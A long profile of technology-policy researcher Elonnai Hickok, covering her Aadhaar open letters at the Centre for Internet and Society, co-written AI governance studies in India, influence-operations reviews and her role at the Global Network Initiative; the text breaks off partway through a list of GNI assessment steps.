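# Elonnai Hickok's career, from the Centre for Internet and Society to the Global Network Initiative

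## Education, privacy research in Bangalore and the rise to chief operating officer

Elonnai Hickok researches technology policy and human rights. By 2010 she was working in Bangalore at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation, and by 2018 she was its chief operating officer. Since September 2022 she has been managing director of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a membership body of companies, civil society groups, academics and investors concerned with free expression and privacy in technology. She is not Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who also works on AI policy.

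CIS started work in June 2008 and registered as a society that August, according to a summary of the *Centre for Internet and Society: Annual Report 2008–09*. Its staff study internet governance (including privacy, free speech and cyber security), access for people with disabilities, copyright and patents, open data and telecoms. In its *2017 - 2018 Annual Report*, CIS said it usually identified an upcoming policy decision, produced research aimed at it, and tried to join the committee that would make the decision, or contributed to the public debate if it could not. CIS also professed "an almost unfailing resolution not to take institutional positions", so it matters who wrote each publication.

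Hickok has a BA in international development and political science from the University of Toronto, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Elonnai Hickok*. It is unclear exactly when she joined the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS). The earliest trace of her there, in the CIS *Annual Report 2010-11*, is a summary she drafted of a campaign meeting against India's new identity scheme, held in New Delhi on 25 August 2010. Two weeks later she reported on a Bangalore lecture about the same scheme. CIS listed her that year as a researcher on its Privacy and Identity projects, and she also wrote about airport body scanners, cloud computing and cybercrime. In January 2011 she spoke on wiretapping at a seminar in Kolkata.

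### The identity scheme and the six letters

Aadhaar, or the Unique Identity (UID) project, gives each resident of India a number tied to fingerprints and iris scans in a central database. The government created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) by executive order in January 2009 to run the project, and officials handed out the first numbers in a village in Maharashtra on 29 September 2010, as Frontline reported. The government asked Parliament for a law only afterwards, with a bill that reached the upper house on 3 December 2010. Within a week, the Speaker had referred it to the Standing Committee on Finance, which had 31 MPs from both houses and was chaired by the opposition politician Yashwant Sinha.

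In outline, a resident enrols in the scheme through an agency acting for a "registrar", such as a state government or a bank, and gives a name, age, gender and address. Someone without papers can bring an "introducer" to vouch for them. The agency takes a photograph, ten fingerprints and iris scans. The UIDAI compares the scans with those of everyone already enrolled, a step called de-duplication, and issues a 12-digit number if it finds no match. Later, when the resident collects a ration or opens a bank account, a device can send the number and a new fingerprint scan to the central database, which returns a yes or a no.

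Most of Hickok's case against the design depends on the distinction between identification and authentication. Identification means searching the whole database for a person who may have enrolled before, while authentication means checking that the person at the counter is the holder of one particular number.

CIS published six open letters to the committee between 6 January and 17 February 2011. According to CIS's annual report, Hickok wrote all six, though her colleague Prasad Krishna posted five of them on the website. A blog reposted the letter on costs as coming from Privacy India (2011), CIS's partner in a series of privacy seminars, with Hickok's signature and her job title at the time, Policy and Advocacy Associate. In an April email, *Finance Committee meeting this Sunday*, Hickok (2011) sent out the committee members' phone numbers and urged people to put their own questions to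 them.

The opening letter, *An Open Letter to the Finance Committee: SCOSTA Standards* (Hickok, 2011), contains the main technical proposal. Hickok asked the committee to keep biometrics for identifying people and to authenticate them with cards that use SCOSTA, an Indian government standard for smart cards.

A card of this kind holds a secret key, and anyone may have the matching public key. The holder unlocks the card with a PIN. In a typical check, the reader sends the card a random number, the card signs it with the secret key, and the reader tests the signature against the public key. The secret key never leaves the card, and the reader does not have to contact a central server. Aadhaar instead verifies your identity by comparing your fingerprint with a record stored alongside everyone else's in the Indian government's database.

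| | SCOSTA smart card | Aadhaar fingerprint check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the person presents | Card and PIN | Number and fingerprint |
| Where the comparison happens | At the reader | In the central database |
| What a thief needs | The card and the PIN | A print lifted from a drinking glass |
| Remedy after a theft | New keys and a new PIN | None, since fingers do not change |
| Damage from one breached database | Partial | Total |

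Hickok's strongest point is about theft, which the UIDAI's design at the time did not really address. The rest of her comparison is lopsided, since she rated the card better on all eight of her criteria. She gave no figure for making and replacing a billion cards, and she did not discuss people who lose the card or tell the shopkeeper their PIN. She described the card as "proven effective for large populations" without naming a population.

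Hickok's argument that biometric checks must be centralised is also inconsistent with her biometrics letter. In that letter, written six weeks later, she proposed storing the fingerprint on the card, so that a service provider could check on the spot that the right person was carrying it. Biometrics therefore did not require centralisation, which the UIDAI had chosen. She also asked in the letter that the central server store no biometrics. That would protect people very well, but it would make de-duplication impossible, because the UIDAI would have nothing to compare the next applicant with. In January, Hickok had accepted that biometrics were useful for de-duplication.

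Her other requests in the biometrics letter were more practical. She wanted security vetting for the registrars' staff, a clear list of what a person could show instead when a fingerprint failed, and published standards matching the strength of the check to the stakes of the transaction. She thought fingerprints alone should be enough only for trivial transactions. She also asked that the authority encrypt each scan, delete the original and compare the encrypted versions. This requires special techniques, because two scans of the same finger are never quite identical and ordinary encryption destroys the resemblance that a match depends on.

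Two letters dealt with money. In the letter on finance and security, Hickok argued that a system which contacts a remote database for every transaction always costs more than one that can check locally, and that logging every transaction adds further cost without catching much fraud. She expressed this as an inequality in which authentication, monitoring and secure storage together cost more than authentication alone. The inequality holds for any positive costs. She did not estimate the size of the difference or how much fraud monitoring might prevent, both of which the committee needed.

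The budget letter is stronger because Hickok works through an example, a ticket inspector on a train. At the time, the inspector looked at the ticket and an identity card and ticked a list. Under Aadhaar, the passenger would give a number and a fingerprint, and the inspector would send them to the central database and wait. If the match failed, the inspector would try the finger up to five times and then ask for other identification. The railway would need more inspectors, and the UIDAI had not counted their wages. Hickok also cited the authority's own pilot study, in which two to five per cent of people had no usable biometrics, or 24 to 60 million people in a country of 1.2 billion. Those who did enrol would have to re-enrol, every five years for children and every ten for adults.

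In the operational design letter, Hickok disputed the idea that a reliable identity check would end corruption in welfare, since a local official could still refuse to hand over the grain even if the check worked perfectly. She listed this alongside more technical failures, such as a dead connection, a false match or worn fingerprints. She pointed out that a person whom the system wrongly rejected could complain to a contact centre, but the UIDAI bore no liability for the lost service. She also noted that people could enrol with just one document from a list of seventeen, a less strict requirement than for a passport.

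The last of the six, the letter on transactions, has probably aged best. Every time a person authenticates, the system creates a record of which number, which device, what time and what result. Hickok wanted such records kept, since auditors need them, but she saw that together they would map a person's life. Her comparison was with the Radia tapes, leaked recordings of a corporate lobbyist's phone calls that were then all over the Indian news: a list of whom the lobbyist called, and when, would have been revealing even without the recordings. She offered three ways to store the records:

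- Split each Aadhaar number, with half in the central database and half at the service provider, so that investigators must go to both.
- Encrypt the records with the public key of an independent custodian, who decrypts them only on proper approval.
- Leave the full records, encrypted, with each service provider, and keep only the number, time and result at the centre.

The custodian scheme looks the most solid of these. Half of a 12-digit number narrows 1.2 billion people to about a thousand, and a device's location would often be enough to identify the person among them. The last option leaves less information in the central record, but the record still shows when and how often a person used the number.

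### What the committee, Parliament and the court did

The government argued that a national identity number would promote inclusion. The Ministry of Planning told the committee that no single document served as proof of identity across India, and that this hurt poor people who moved for work the most. A number valid everywhere would let them claim benefits, it said, and removing duplicates would save public money. The ministry put biometric matching errors below one per cent and said enrolment was voluntary.

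In October 2011 the committee's secretariat emailed a version of this argument to the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), which published the email. It called the comparison with SCOSTA invalid because SCOSTA was only a standard for card-based authentication, while Aadhaar had wider aims, and it noted that any agency could still issue its own smart cards. The secretariat asked CIS, "do you agree with the following view? If not, please justify". CIS took the view to be the committee's own, but the wording looks more like a committee testing a witness.

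Hickok signed the reply, *CIS Comments on Finance Committee Statements to Open Letters on Unique Identity* (2011). She wrote that card authentication works offline, so it reaches the unconnected villages that the government said it wanted to include. If agencies issued their own cards, she argued, they would need their own databases of keys, and Aadhaar would be redundant. She went well beyond her January position on de-duplication, arguing that an operator could defeat the check by mixing two people's prints or editing the image, and that banks acting as registrars had a motive to invent customers. She asked for legal immunity so that researchers could audit the software. She also drew on *Seventh Open Letter to the Finance Commitee*, in which the CIS fellow Hans Varghese Mathews analysed the statistics of false matches. CIS took his result to mean that the system had to be a thousand times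 more accurate than the UIDAI's contracts required.

The reply ended with an offer to travel to Delhi and testify at CIS's expense, but the committee had already heard its last outside experts in July, and CIS was not among them.

A month later the Standing Committee on Finance rejected the bill. In its report, *The National Identification Authority of India Bill, 2010* (2011), the committee called the technology "untested, unreliable", complained that nobody had compared Aadhaar's costs with those of existing documents, and wanted a data protection law first. It noted that failures might reach 15 per cent because so many Indians do manual labour. These points are all close to those in Hickok's letters, but the committee had heard similar ones from the economist R. Ramakumar, the legal researcher Usha Ramanathan and others. Some of its main worries, such as illegal immigrants getting numbers,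 were not in her letters. The secretariat's email proves only that someone on the committee's side read the SCOSTA letter.

Despite the rejection, the UIDAI kept enrolling people under its executive order. In 2016 a new government introduced a new bill, which Parliament passed that March. According to The Wire's *Aadhaar Bill Fails to Incorporate Standing Committee's Suggestions*, the bill left many of the committee's objections unanswered.

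On 26 September 2018, the Supreme Court upheld most of the resulting Act by four votes to one in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. The state could still require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax. The judges struck down the clause that let private companies demand it, and the rules that made people link it to bank accounts and mobile phones.

The ruling matched Hickok's arguments only in part. It came closest to her position on transaction records, where the court cut the time the UIDAI may keep authentication logs from five years to six months and refused to accept the government's rule on storing metadata as written. It went against her position on the central database. The majority did not believe that the design would produce a surveillance state, and it held that no less intrusive measure would achieve the same purpose. A smart card is the obvious candidate for such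 a measure, but a constitutional ruling is a poor test of an engineering proposal, and it remains unknown whether a SCOSTA scheme would have served India better.

Leaks of Aadhaar data provide another partial test, with mixed results. In 2017 CIS found that four government projects had published people's Aadhaar numbers and financial details on their own websites. The UIDAI later admitted to 210 such sites, according to press coverage listed in CIS's 2017–18 report. These leaks came from the agencies around the central database, the kind of local holders that Hickok had wanted to entrust with more of the records.

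Aadhaar has since grown to well over a billion numbers and still uses a central biometric database. Parliament amended the Act in 2019 to let banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar from customers who volunteer it, and the government opened authentication to more private bodies in January 2025.

### Privacy bills, DNA and data held abroad

The committee had asked for a data protection law, and CIS drafted the Privacy (Protection) Bill of 2013 in response. The bill covered both personal data and state surveillance, with a privacy commission to enforce the rules. CIS discussed drafts that year at a series of round-tables with two industry bodies, the Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce and Industry and the Data Security Council of India. The round-tables were similar in format to the 2011 "Privacy Matters" seminars, in which Hickok had taken part in Kolkata, Bangalore and Ahmedabad.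 The bill was an institutional draft and should not be attributed to her personally. No government adopted it, and India had no general data protection law until 2023.

Between those efforts she co-wrote *Fostering Freedom Online*, an international study that UNESCO published at the end of 2014. The University of Pennsylvania's repository lists four authors, including Hickok and Rebecca MacKinnon. The study examined internet intermediaries, the companies that stand between people who post things and people who read them, such as internet providers, search engines and social networks. MacKinnon and Allon Bar led the case studies, with 16 researchers on several continents, according to infojustice. The team overlapped with Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores companies on free expression and privacy and for which Hickok also consulted. The main finding was that national law strongly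 influences what these companies do, but that they keep real discretion over many policies affecting speech and privacy. That discretion matters for her later career, because an organisation like GNI has a purpose only if companies have some room to choose.

The Centre for Internet and Society lists two posts by Hickok from August 2017 on a draft DNA profiling law. India's Law Commission had just proposed a board to regulate laboratories and a set of DNA data banks for use in criminal cases and in tracing missing people. One post compared the bill's provisions, and the other was a piece whose title called for "a lot more discussion". The government introduced versions of the bill in 2018 and 2019, a parliamentary committee examined it, and ministers withdrew it in 2023. Many others had objected by then, and there is no evidence that her posts contributed to the withdrawal.

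A year later, in *An Analysis of the CLOUD Act and Implications for India*, Hickok and Kharbanda took up the difficulty of getting evidence held abroad. Indian police who want subscriber details or location data from an American company can ask the company directly. For the content of messages, they have to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, a slow process between governments. The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018, allows the US government to sign agreements that let foreign investigators request content directly from American companies, if the investigators' country has laws that protect rights well enough. Unlike the Aadhaar letters, this work dealt with a real police need, and the treaty process that safeguarded privacy also held up investigations.

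Hickok presented the paper in Washington on 18 September 2018, at an event GNI organised in a Senate office building, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Forecasting the Implications of the CLOUD Act Around the World* (2018). She also wrote a longer CIS study of the treaty process, *Cross Border Data-Sharing and India*, with Sinha and other colleagues. After Britain and Australia had concluded executive agreements with the United States, Srinivasan and Chhel reported in *India's Proposed Data Protection Law and an India-US Executive Agreement* that India still had none, and they doubted that its legal system could meet the American conditions.

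### Chief operating officer

Privacy Conference 2018's *Elonnai Hickok*, a speaker's biography, gives Hickok's title as chief operating officer and says she led CIS's privacy, surveillance and cyber security work. CIS's 2017–18 annual report gives the same title but lists "big data" instead of cyber security. The date of her appointment is uncertain. A pay table for March 2018 in the same report lists her among the consultants as "Director Policy", so either the promotion was very recent or CIS used titles loosely.

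Her duties in the post are also unclear. CIS had 58 people at the time, counting consultants, and received about 48 million rupees in grants that year, so it had substantial operations to manage. Yet the duties described in both biographies are those of a head of research, and neither mentions budgets or staff. She continued to produce her own work through 2018, including on AI policy for CIS. She also represented CIS as an alternate member of the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI). *Elonnai Hickok Joins GNI's Academic Constituency*, published by GNI in November 2020, refers to her time as chief operating officer in the past tense.

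## The AI research at the Centre for Internet and Society

Around 2018, Hickok co-wrote seven CIS publications on AI: four case studies of how different sectors used it, responses to two government reports, and a policy agenda. Because all seven were joint work, it is hard to say which ideas were hers. CIS was also researching automation and the future of work in India.

The case studies covered health, banking, manufacturing and government. Hickok wrote the health study with Yesha Paul, Amber Sinha and Udbhav Tiwari, the banking study with Saman Goudarzi and Sinha, the manufacturing study with G. Jujjavarapu and Sinha, and the government study with Arindrajit Basu. She is the only person who co-wrote all four, though none lists her as first author. It is unclear whether she formally ran the programme, because her biography for Privacy Conference 2018 does not include AI among the research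 areas she led. "Senior author" is probably the most accurate description. In her profile in the A+ Alliance's Global Directory, she described her AI work as mostly about how governments regulate the technology. She also wanted to study "feminist" approaches to AI, which for her included asking how people frame a system's objectives, which metrics they use and where they draw red lines.

The Centre for Internet and Society's *Artificial Intelligence in India* describes the case studies as drafts and says Google India paid for them. It is unclear who paid for the research on work. Google sells AI, so the conflict of interest is obvious, but there is no sign that it softened the conclusions. Hickok and her colleagues wanted tougher terms for companies that supply AI to the state, and in one of the responses they criticised Google's ethical principles as a cost-benefit exercise.

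CIS also belonged to the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies and civil society groups. The consortium announced its first working group, on labour and the economy, in *“AI, Labor, and the Economy” Working Group launches in New York City* (2018). Hickok and Michael Chui of the McKinsey Global Institute co-chaired the group, which launched in April 2018. It could commission research and suggest good practice, but its recommendations were not binding.

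Of the first two studies published in any detail, the one on healthcare had the better evidence. For *Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Industry in India*, Paul, Hickok and colleagues used interviews and a roundtable as well as news items and company websites. They sorted products by whether the AI describes (spots a subtle wrist fracture), predicts (warns of a heart attack) or prescribes (suggests a treatment). They concluded that AI seemed to be reducing economic disparities in Indian healthcare, because most of the projects they found were meant for rural or poor patients. That is evidence of what the companies intended, but only data on patients could show whether the disparities were shrinking.

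In banking, Hickok and her co-authors found mostly chatbots. They thought credit scoring and fraud detection mattered more, but these were less well documented. The Centre for Internet and Society said it removed the interview quotations from the banking draft in June 2018 while it confirmed them.

### The government case study

Basu and Hickok defined AI in *Artificial Intelligence in the Governance Sector in India* as "a dynamic learning system that can be used in decision making". Their rule of thumb was that AI replaces the brain while automation replaces the muscles, and they counted even a repetitive decision as automation. This distinction is awkward because most machine learning in use at the time repeatedly made the same kind of decision, such as whether to approve a loan.

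They did not keep to the definition. Their examples of AI included a bomb-disposal robot that soldiers steer by remote control from up to 500 metres away, and a school learning platform that they said "would certainly benefit" from AI.

The study, marked "working draft" on every page, covered five sub-sectors:

- **Law enforcement.** In Punjab, an officer could photograph a suspect, and an app would compare the face with digitised criminal records and return the person's history within minutes.
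- **Education.** Andhra Pradesh planned to combine several databases and use Microsoft's software to find children at risk of dropping out of school.
- **Defence.** A start-up analysed seasonal data on border crossings to estimate when infiltration was likely.
- **Judicial decisions.** Basu and Hickok found no Indian examples and discussed American software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending.
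- **Other government functions.** Microsoft and a crop research institute texted farmers the best date to sow.

For the Indian examples they relied on press releases, media briefings and newspaper articles, and hoped to add first-hand information later, so the study is best read as a survey of announcements. In a draft finished after July 2018, they repeated a newspaper forecast that five states would have predictive policing by March 2018, without checking whether this had happened. They also gave the number of companies developing AI for government as 38 and then as 35, while their counts for the five sub-sectors add up to 33.

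The paper's main finding, that most uses of AI in Indian government were still "on the horizon", is more reliable than the details. Press releases usually exaggerate how widely a technology is used, so if even these described mostly plans and pilots, actual use was probably smaller still. The exception is secret systems used by the police and military, which aren't announced in press releases. Basu and Hickok also found that private companies were building most of the technology, and that Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka were ahead of other states. They saw the delay as a chance for India to learn from American, British and Chinese mistakes before buying similar systems.

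### Delhi's crime map

One of the few systems already running was the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System, which Delhi Police developed with the Indian Space Research Organisation. It plotted calls to the police helpline on satellite images. A clustering algorithm then grouped calls that were close together and marked the densest groups as hot spots.

The algorithm forecast where and when crime was likely, but did not name suspects. Delhi Police redrew the map every 15 days. If forty people reported stolen phones from a few streets around a metro station in two weeks, and two people reported them from a housing estate a kilometre away, the algorithm would mark the streets around the station. Commanders would then send patrols there on the assumption that the next two weeks would resemble the last. A related project drew on a dozen crime databases to identify gangs in an area and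 to examine people, including victims and witnesses, who had been near a crime scene.

Basu and Hickok worried most about a feedback loop in such systems, an idea they took from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. People usually report a murder, but the police record minor drug possession mostly when an officer happens to be there. If patrols find drugs at the metro station, its crime figures rise, and the police send more patrols there based on the next map. The forecast also looks accurate, because the police did find crime where they used the software to look. Helpline calls are less prone to this problem than arrest records because they come from the public, but people who distrust the police may not call.

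The study has no separate list of safeguards for Delhi. Applied to the crime map, its general recommendations would require roughly this:

- Before using the system, the police assess its likely effects, tell the public, invite comments and let outside researchers review the assessment. They take special care over communities that are unlikely to speak up.
- The police can show a rational connection between the way the software classifies neighbourhoods and the prevention of crime, and any intrusion on rights is proportionate to that aim.
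- Officers monitor the software continuously and take the final decision themselves.
- Anyone whom the system affects can challenge the result in court, and an independent expert can examine the algorithm even if a private company owns it.
- The supplier's contract includes duties of transparency, and a standing committee keeps evaluating the system.

Several of these come from a checklist by the British researcher Marion Oswald and colleagues, who had studied a police risk tool in Durham. Basu and Hickok also borrowed their idea of "experimental proportionality", under which a court would let a public body run a pilot if the body had a legitimate aim and a plausible theory of how the system would help. The court would hold a second hearing once there were results.

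That is a sensible compromise for a new technology, but it depends on how the police measure the results. If Delhi Police counted arrests in hot spots, the feedback loop would bias the evidence. A fairer test would be to send extra patrols to a random half of the hot spots and compare how many crimes the public reported in each half. Basu and Hickok noted that nobody had yet assessed how criminals in India responded to predictive policing.

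### Replies to the task force and NITI Aayog

CIS responded to both AI plans that the government published in 2018. The first came in March from the AI Task Force, an 18-member group set up by the commerce ministry. Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah (2018) pointed out in *The AI Task Force Report* that 11 of the group's members came from AI research and industry, only two were women, and civil society was notably absent.

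Hickok and her co-authors disagreed most sharply with the task force over Aadhaar. The task force thought the identity scheme would help AI in India by creating jobs in data collection, gathering reliable data and serving as a store of Indian data. It also assumed that the Aadhaar Act and the Supreme Court's 2017 judgment on privacy already adequately protected consumers' data. Hickok and her co-authors replied that the court had not yet decided whether Aadhaar was constitutional. The court settled that point three months later by upholding most of the scheme. They also objected that a judgment recognising a right to privacy does not set rules for what a company may do with the data it holds, and India still had no general law that did so after the ruling.

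On national security, the task force had discussed the cost of AI and India's capacity to build it. Hickok and colleagues wanted agencies to conduct human rights impact assessments, which study how a system might affect rights such as privacy and free expression before it is used. They also thought the government should delay nationwide AI surveillance until India had a privacy law and had revised its surveillance rules. This order was reasonable, but they did not say what an agency should do about an urgent threat in the meantime.

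They also found that the task force had suggested auditing AI for bias without explaining how a system might discriminate by caste or gender. And they noted that it had discussed liability only for certain kinds of machine, leaving open who is responsible when software makes a harmful decision about someone. These criticisms were fair, but Hickok and her co-authors gave no worked example of caste bias themselves and did not propose a liability rule.

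They also praised the report's attention to disabled people, including AI for sign language, and its plan for a national AI mission with 12 billion rupees over five years. They welcomed the ambition to help write international rules, and overall they called the report "a progressive step".

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published its discussion paper in June. *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, a response by Abraham, Hickok and seven colleagues, said it handled ethics in more detail than the task force had. But it left out disability, which the task force had covered, as well as manufacturing and defence. They objected most strongly to NITI Aayog's suggestion that smart cities monitor people's movements in public and their activity on social media. Such a system would watch everyone, whereas police normally need reasonable grounds to suspect someone.

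The demands in this response were firmer than those in the reply to the task force. Abraham and colleagues wanted the public to be able to audit AI that the government uses, especially where it affects fundamental rights. They wanted a human in the loop, able to review or overrule the system, wherever there was a significant risk to safety or rights. They also wanted a mandatory kill switch on every "kinetic" AI system, which presumably means any system that moves in the physical world.

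The kill switch is too blunt as a universal rule, since a driverless car that stops dead on a motorway is dangerous. Public audit is a better idea, but an auditor could learn little about a machine-learning system from its source code alone, because most of its behaviour depends on the data used to train it. The auditor would also need the trained model and some of that data, which might be private. Abraham and colleagues did acknowledge another trade-off, that a more complex system may be more accurate but harder to explain.

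Both responses complained that the government had released its plan quietly and had not asked for public comments.

### The policy agenda

In September, *AI in India* (Sinha, Hickok and Basu, 2018) gathered these ideas into a list of recommendations. Long passages are nearly identical to passages in the government case study, so the two should not count as independent support for the same ideas.

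The recommendations start from the Indian state's constitutional duty to respect fundamental rights when it performs a public function, which still applies when it hires a company to run the software. Sinha and colleagues therefore wanted standard government contracts that require suppliers to be transparent and to accept continuing evaluation. They were stricter about the state than about private companies partly because courts had not settled how far fundamental rights bind companies acting on their own account.

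They also wanted regulation to vary with risk. They suggested more oversight for systems that can do serious harm, for systems that model human behaviour rather than forecast the weather, and for systems used by police officers rather than farmers. They described high-risk uses in areas such as health and transport as "safety critical", and suggested adding some uses in defence and law enforcement. They credited the term to the "Global Partnership on AI", an intergovernmental body that did not exist until 2020. They almost certainly meant the Partnership on AI, which CIS belonged to and which had safety-critical AI as one of its themes.

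Transparency requirements would also be tiered, with how much an organisation had to disclose depending on the possible harm, the sensitivity of the data and who was using the system. An ordinary user might get a short explanation, while an oversight body would get much more. The authors did not think an explanation had to trace every calculation. For a rejected loan, it could include the factor that counted most, or a change that would have led to a different result, such as a higher income. They left some practical questions open, including whether a chatbot must disclose that it is a chatbot.

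They asked for a privacy law covering both companies and the state. They liked the data impact assessments in a law that a government committee had just drafted, but objected that the draft gave people no right to learn the logic of an automated decision, or to opt out of such decisions in some circumstances.

NITI Aayog had proposed that India become a "garage" for emerging economies, a place to develop AI that other countries could use. Sinha and colleagues saw the appeal of leadership but did not want Indians to become test subjects, so they suggested requiring a clear benefit to India. In the government case study, Basu and Hickok had also worried that companies would test a product in India and then leave, and they wanted the processing to happen in India to keep developers accountable. The agenda supports local processing less strongly and expresses doubt that the law should force companies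 to store data in the country.

The agenda supported measures that could help industry, such as open government data, public research money and "sandboxes", in which companies test products under relaxed rules. It was also sympathetic to health start-ups that found clinical trials too slow and expensive, but insisted that any alternative be rigorous.

### How the recommendations fared

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. The government issued the Act's rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months before most duties applied. The same month, the IT ministry published its India AI Governance Guidelines, which are mostly voluntary.

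| Recommendation in 2018 | Indian policy since |
| --- | --- |
| A privacy law for companies and the state | The 2023 Act covers both, but the central government can exempt its own agencies |
| Rights to an explanation of automated decisions and to opt out | Neither is in the Act, though organisations must keep data accurate if they use it for decisions about a person |
| Impact assessments, with public notice and comment | Yearly assessments and audits, but only for data holders that the government designates, and with no public comment |
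| Human control of high-risk AI | The guidelines recommend human oversight, without a general legal duty |
| A review of existing sector laws before new ones | The guidelines take much the same approach |
| Public consultation on AI policy | The ministry published a draft of the guidelines for comment in January 2025 |

The agenda had also asked how a privacy law should treat publicly available data that companies use to train AI. Parliament settled much of this in the companies' favour by excluding from the Act personal data that people have made public themselves. On disclosure, the government amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require labels on AI-generated images, audio and video. The labels help people who see fake videos, but they don't help loan applicants who have been rejected by a machine.

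There is no evidence that CIS caused any of these changes. Impact assessments and regulation by sector were common proposals by 2018, and Hickok and her co-authors openly borrowed much of their scheme from researchers in Britain and the United States.

The ministry favours lighter regulation, arguing that existing laws deal with many of the harms AI can do and that strict rules made too early would hold back useful products. "Innovation over Restraint" is one of its seven principles. The CIS research gives this some support. Basu and Hickok had found little AI in government to regulate, and detailed rules written in 2018 would not have anticipated the chatbots that became popular four years later. Compliance also costs a start-up proportionately more than it costs Google. Abraham and colleagues acknowledged that India had a limited budget for regulators, but neither their paper nor the agenda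 includes an estimate of what its proposals would cost.

These arguments are good for a farming app but much weaker for the police, because a resident of Delhi cannot switch police forces the way a farmer can delete an app. Yet the Act is lightest on the police, for whom CIS researchers wanted the strictest rules. Police who process personal data to prevent or investigate crime must keep it secure, but the Act does not require them to get consent, give people access to their records or carry out an impact assessment. Anyone challenging Delhi's crime map would still have to rely mainly on the constitution, as in 2018.

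## Independent work and the Global Network Initiative

It is unclear exactly when Hickok left CIS, but she had done so by 4 November 2020, when the Global Network Initiative (GNI) welcomed her to its academic group as an independent expert. She had previously been an alternate on GNI's board, representing CIS, one of GNI's civil society members.

She spent much of the next two years working on how to deal with harmful content online. She was a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and a policy consultant to AI4Dignity, a research project at LMU Munich.

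### Influence operations and extreme speech

Influence operations are organised attempts to sway a population, for example through a government's network of fake social media accounts. Researchers from Princeton University's Empirical Studies of Conflict Project reviewed the evidence on whether these operations work, and then on what works against them. Hickok co-wrote Carnegie's summaries of both reviews.

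In *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations*, Bateman, Hickok and colleagues (2021) reviewed 82 studies published between 1995 and 2020. They concluded that influence operations can measurably change what people believe and do, but that the research did not yet answer policymakers' most pressing questions. *Mass media propaganda and social influence*, an outside re-analysis of the same studies, supported this conclusion but found that the effects were small.

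For the second review, the Princeton team looked for studies that compared people who saw a countermeasure with people who did not. The studies also had to concern a specific group exposed to a real or experimental operation, meet minimum statistical standards and be relevant to policy. The team found 223 such studies, the oldest from 1972. *Measuring the Efficacy of Influence Operations Countermeasures* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) reported that fact-checking makes people less likely to believe or share false information. Design also affects how well countermeasures work. In one study, video fact-checks worked better than long articles, and YouTube's label for state media worked better in a colour that stood out. Exaggerated warnings can backfire, because people may then distrust accurate ones.

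This is weaker support for fact-checking than it sounds. Of the 223 studies, 194 were surveys, lab experiments or simulations of social media, and most of the subjects were American. Only 6 per cent of the studies measured what people did offline, and only 2 per cent measured what they did online. People who tell a researcher they wouldn't share a false story may still share it.

The gaps in the research were probably the more useful finding. Bateman and colleagues found almost no rigorous research on removing accounts, changing recommendation algorithms or limiting targeted advertising, all of which governments and platforms were discussing or already doing. None of the 223 studies had tested redirection, which invites users to click through to a reliable source, although platforms used it more than any other product feature. More than two years later, in *Countering Disinformation Effectively*,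 Bateman and Jackson (2024) still found large gaps and expected progress to take decades.

AI4Dignity dealt with a narrower problem, the software that platforms use to find hateful posts. Hickok was the second of seven authors on its policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence, Extreme Speech, and the Challenges of Online Content Moderation* (Udupa, Hickok and colleagues, 2021). The brief divides "extreme speech" into derogatory speech, which is uncivil and may target politicians as well as minorities; exclusionary speech, which calls for shutting out a vulnerable group; and dangerous speech, which has a reasonable chance of triggering violence or other harm.

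The scheme distinguishes rude criticism of a minister, which may deserve protection, from an attack on a minority, which does not. But its categories overlap. Udupa and colleagues classed an attack on a religion as exclusionary if it was likely to trigger violence against believers, which also fits their definition of dangerous speech. This overlap can lead to inconsistent labels, and a model trained on them will learn the inconsistency.

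They worried mainly that AI misses context. It may take down a news report about extremists, or overlook abuse in a language for which it has little training data. To address this, AI4Dignity had fact-checkers and ethnographers work with the developers to identify and categorise such speech. The brief recommends that companies do this routinely, not only around elections, and employ their moderators directly.

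Udupa and colleagues also warned against laws that require companies to moderate with AI, because a company then decides what is illegal without a judge. The technology has since changed considerably. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), by the European civil society organisation ECNL, examines moderation by large language models, which can take in more context than older classifiers. ECNL still found that automated moderation was not transparent enough.

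### Managing director

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) announced Hickok as managing director on 24 September 2022 in *GNI Welcomes New Additions to Staff*. In November 2026, GNI had a small team for an organisation that holds Google and Meta to account. Its *Team* page listed Jason Pielemeier as executive director, Hickok as managing director, five other staff and a consultant. Hickok helps Pielemeier lead the organisation and is responsible for strengthening and growing it.

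She also sits on several advisory bodies, which give her access to policymakers but no power to make decisions. She co-chairs the Advisory Network of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that have promised to support human rights online. She is a member of the independent advisory committee of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies founded, and of the network advising on the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to remove terrorist content. The OECD lists her as a civil society member of its Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability.

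She has also kept up some research. LMU Munich lists her as a visiting fellow in a group studying messaging apps, encryption and extreme speech. She takes part in the group in an individual capacity.

### How GNI assesses a company

Each of GNI's four member groups (companies, civil society organisations, academics and investors) has seats on its board. GNI started in 2008 with 22 members, including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, and had grown to 125 by the end of 2025, according to its *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

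The Global Network Initiative's principles cover what a company should do when complying with a government demand would violate users' free expression or privacy. The company should obey local law. Where that law falls short of international human rights standards, the company should avoid or minimize the harm, according to the initiative's *Assessment FAQ*.

Suppose the police ask a messaging company for the details of everyone in a group that organised a protest. The company could check whether the police had followed their own country's procedures, ask them to narrow the request to one suspect, or go to court. If all of that failed, it might still hand over the data without breaking GNI's principles, because members promise to push back on such requests, not to refuse them in every case.

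GNI has an outside assessor check on each company every two to three years. New members first assess themselves after a year. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. The company chooses an assessor from a list that GNI has accredited and agrees the cost with it. The assessor must be independent of the company and may not take a job there for 12 months after the assessment.
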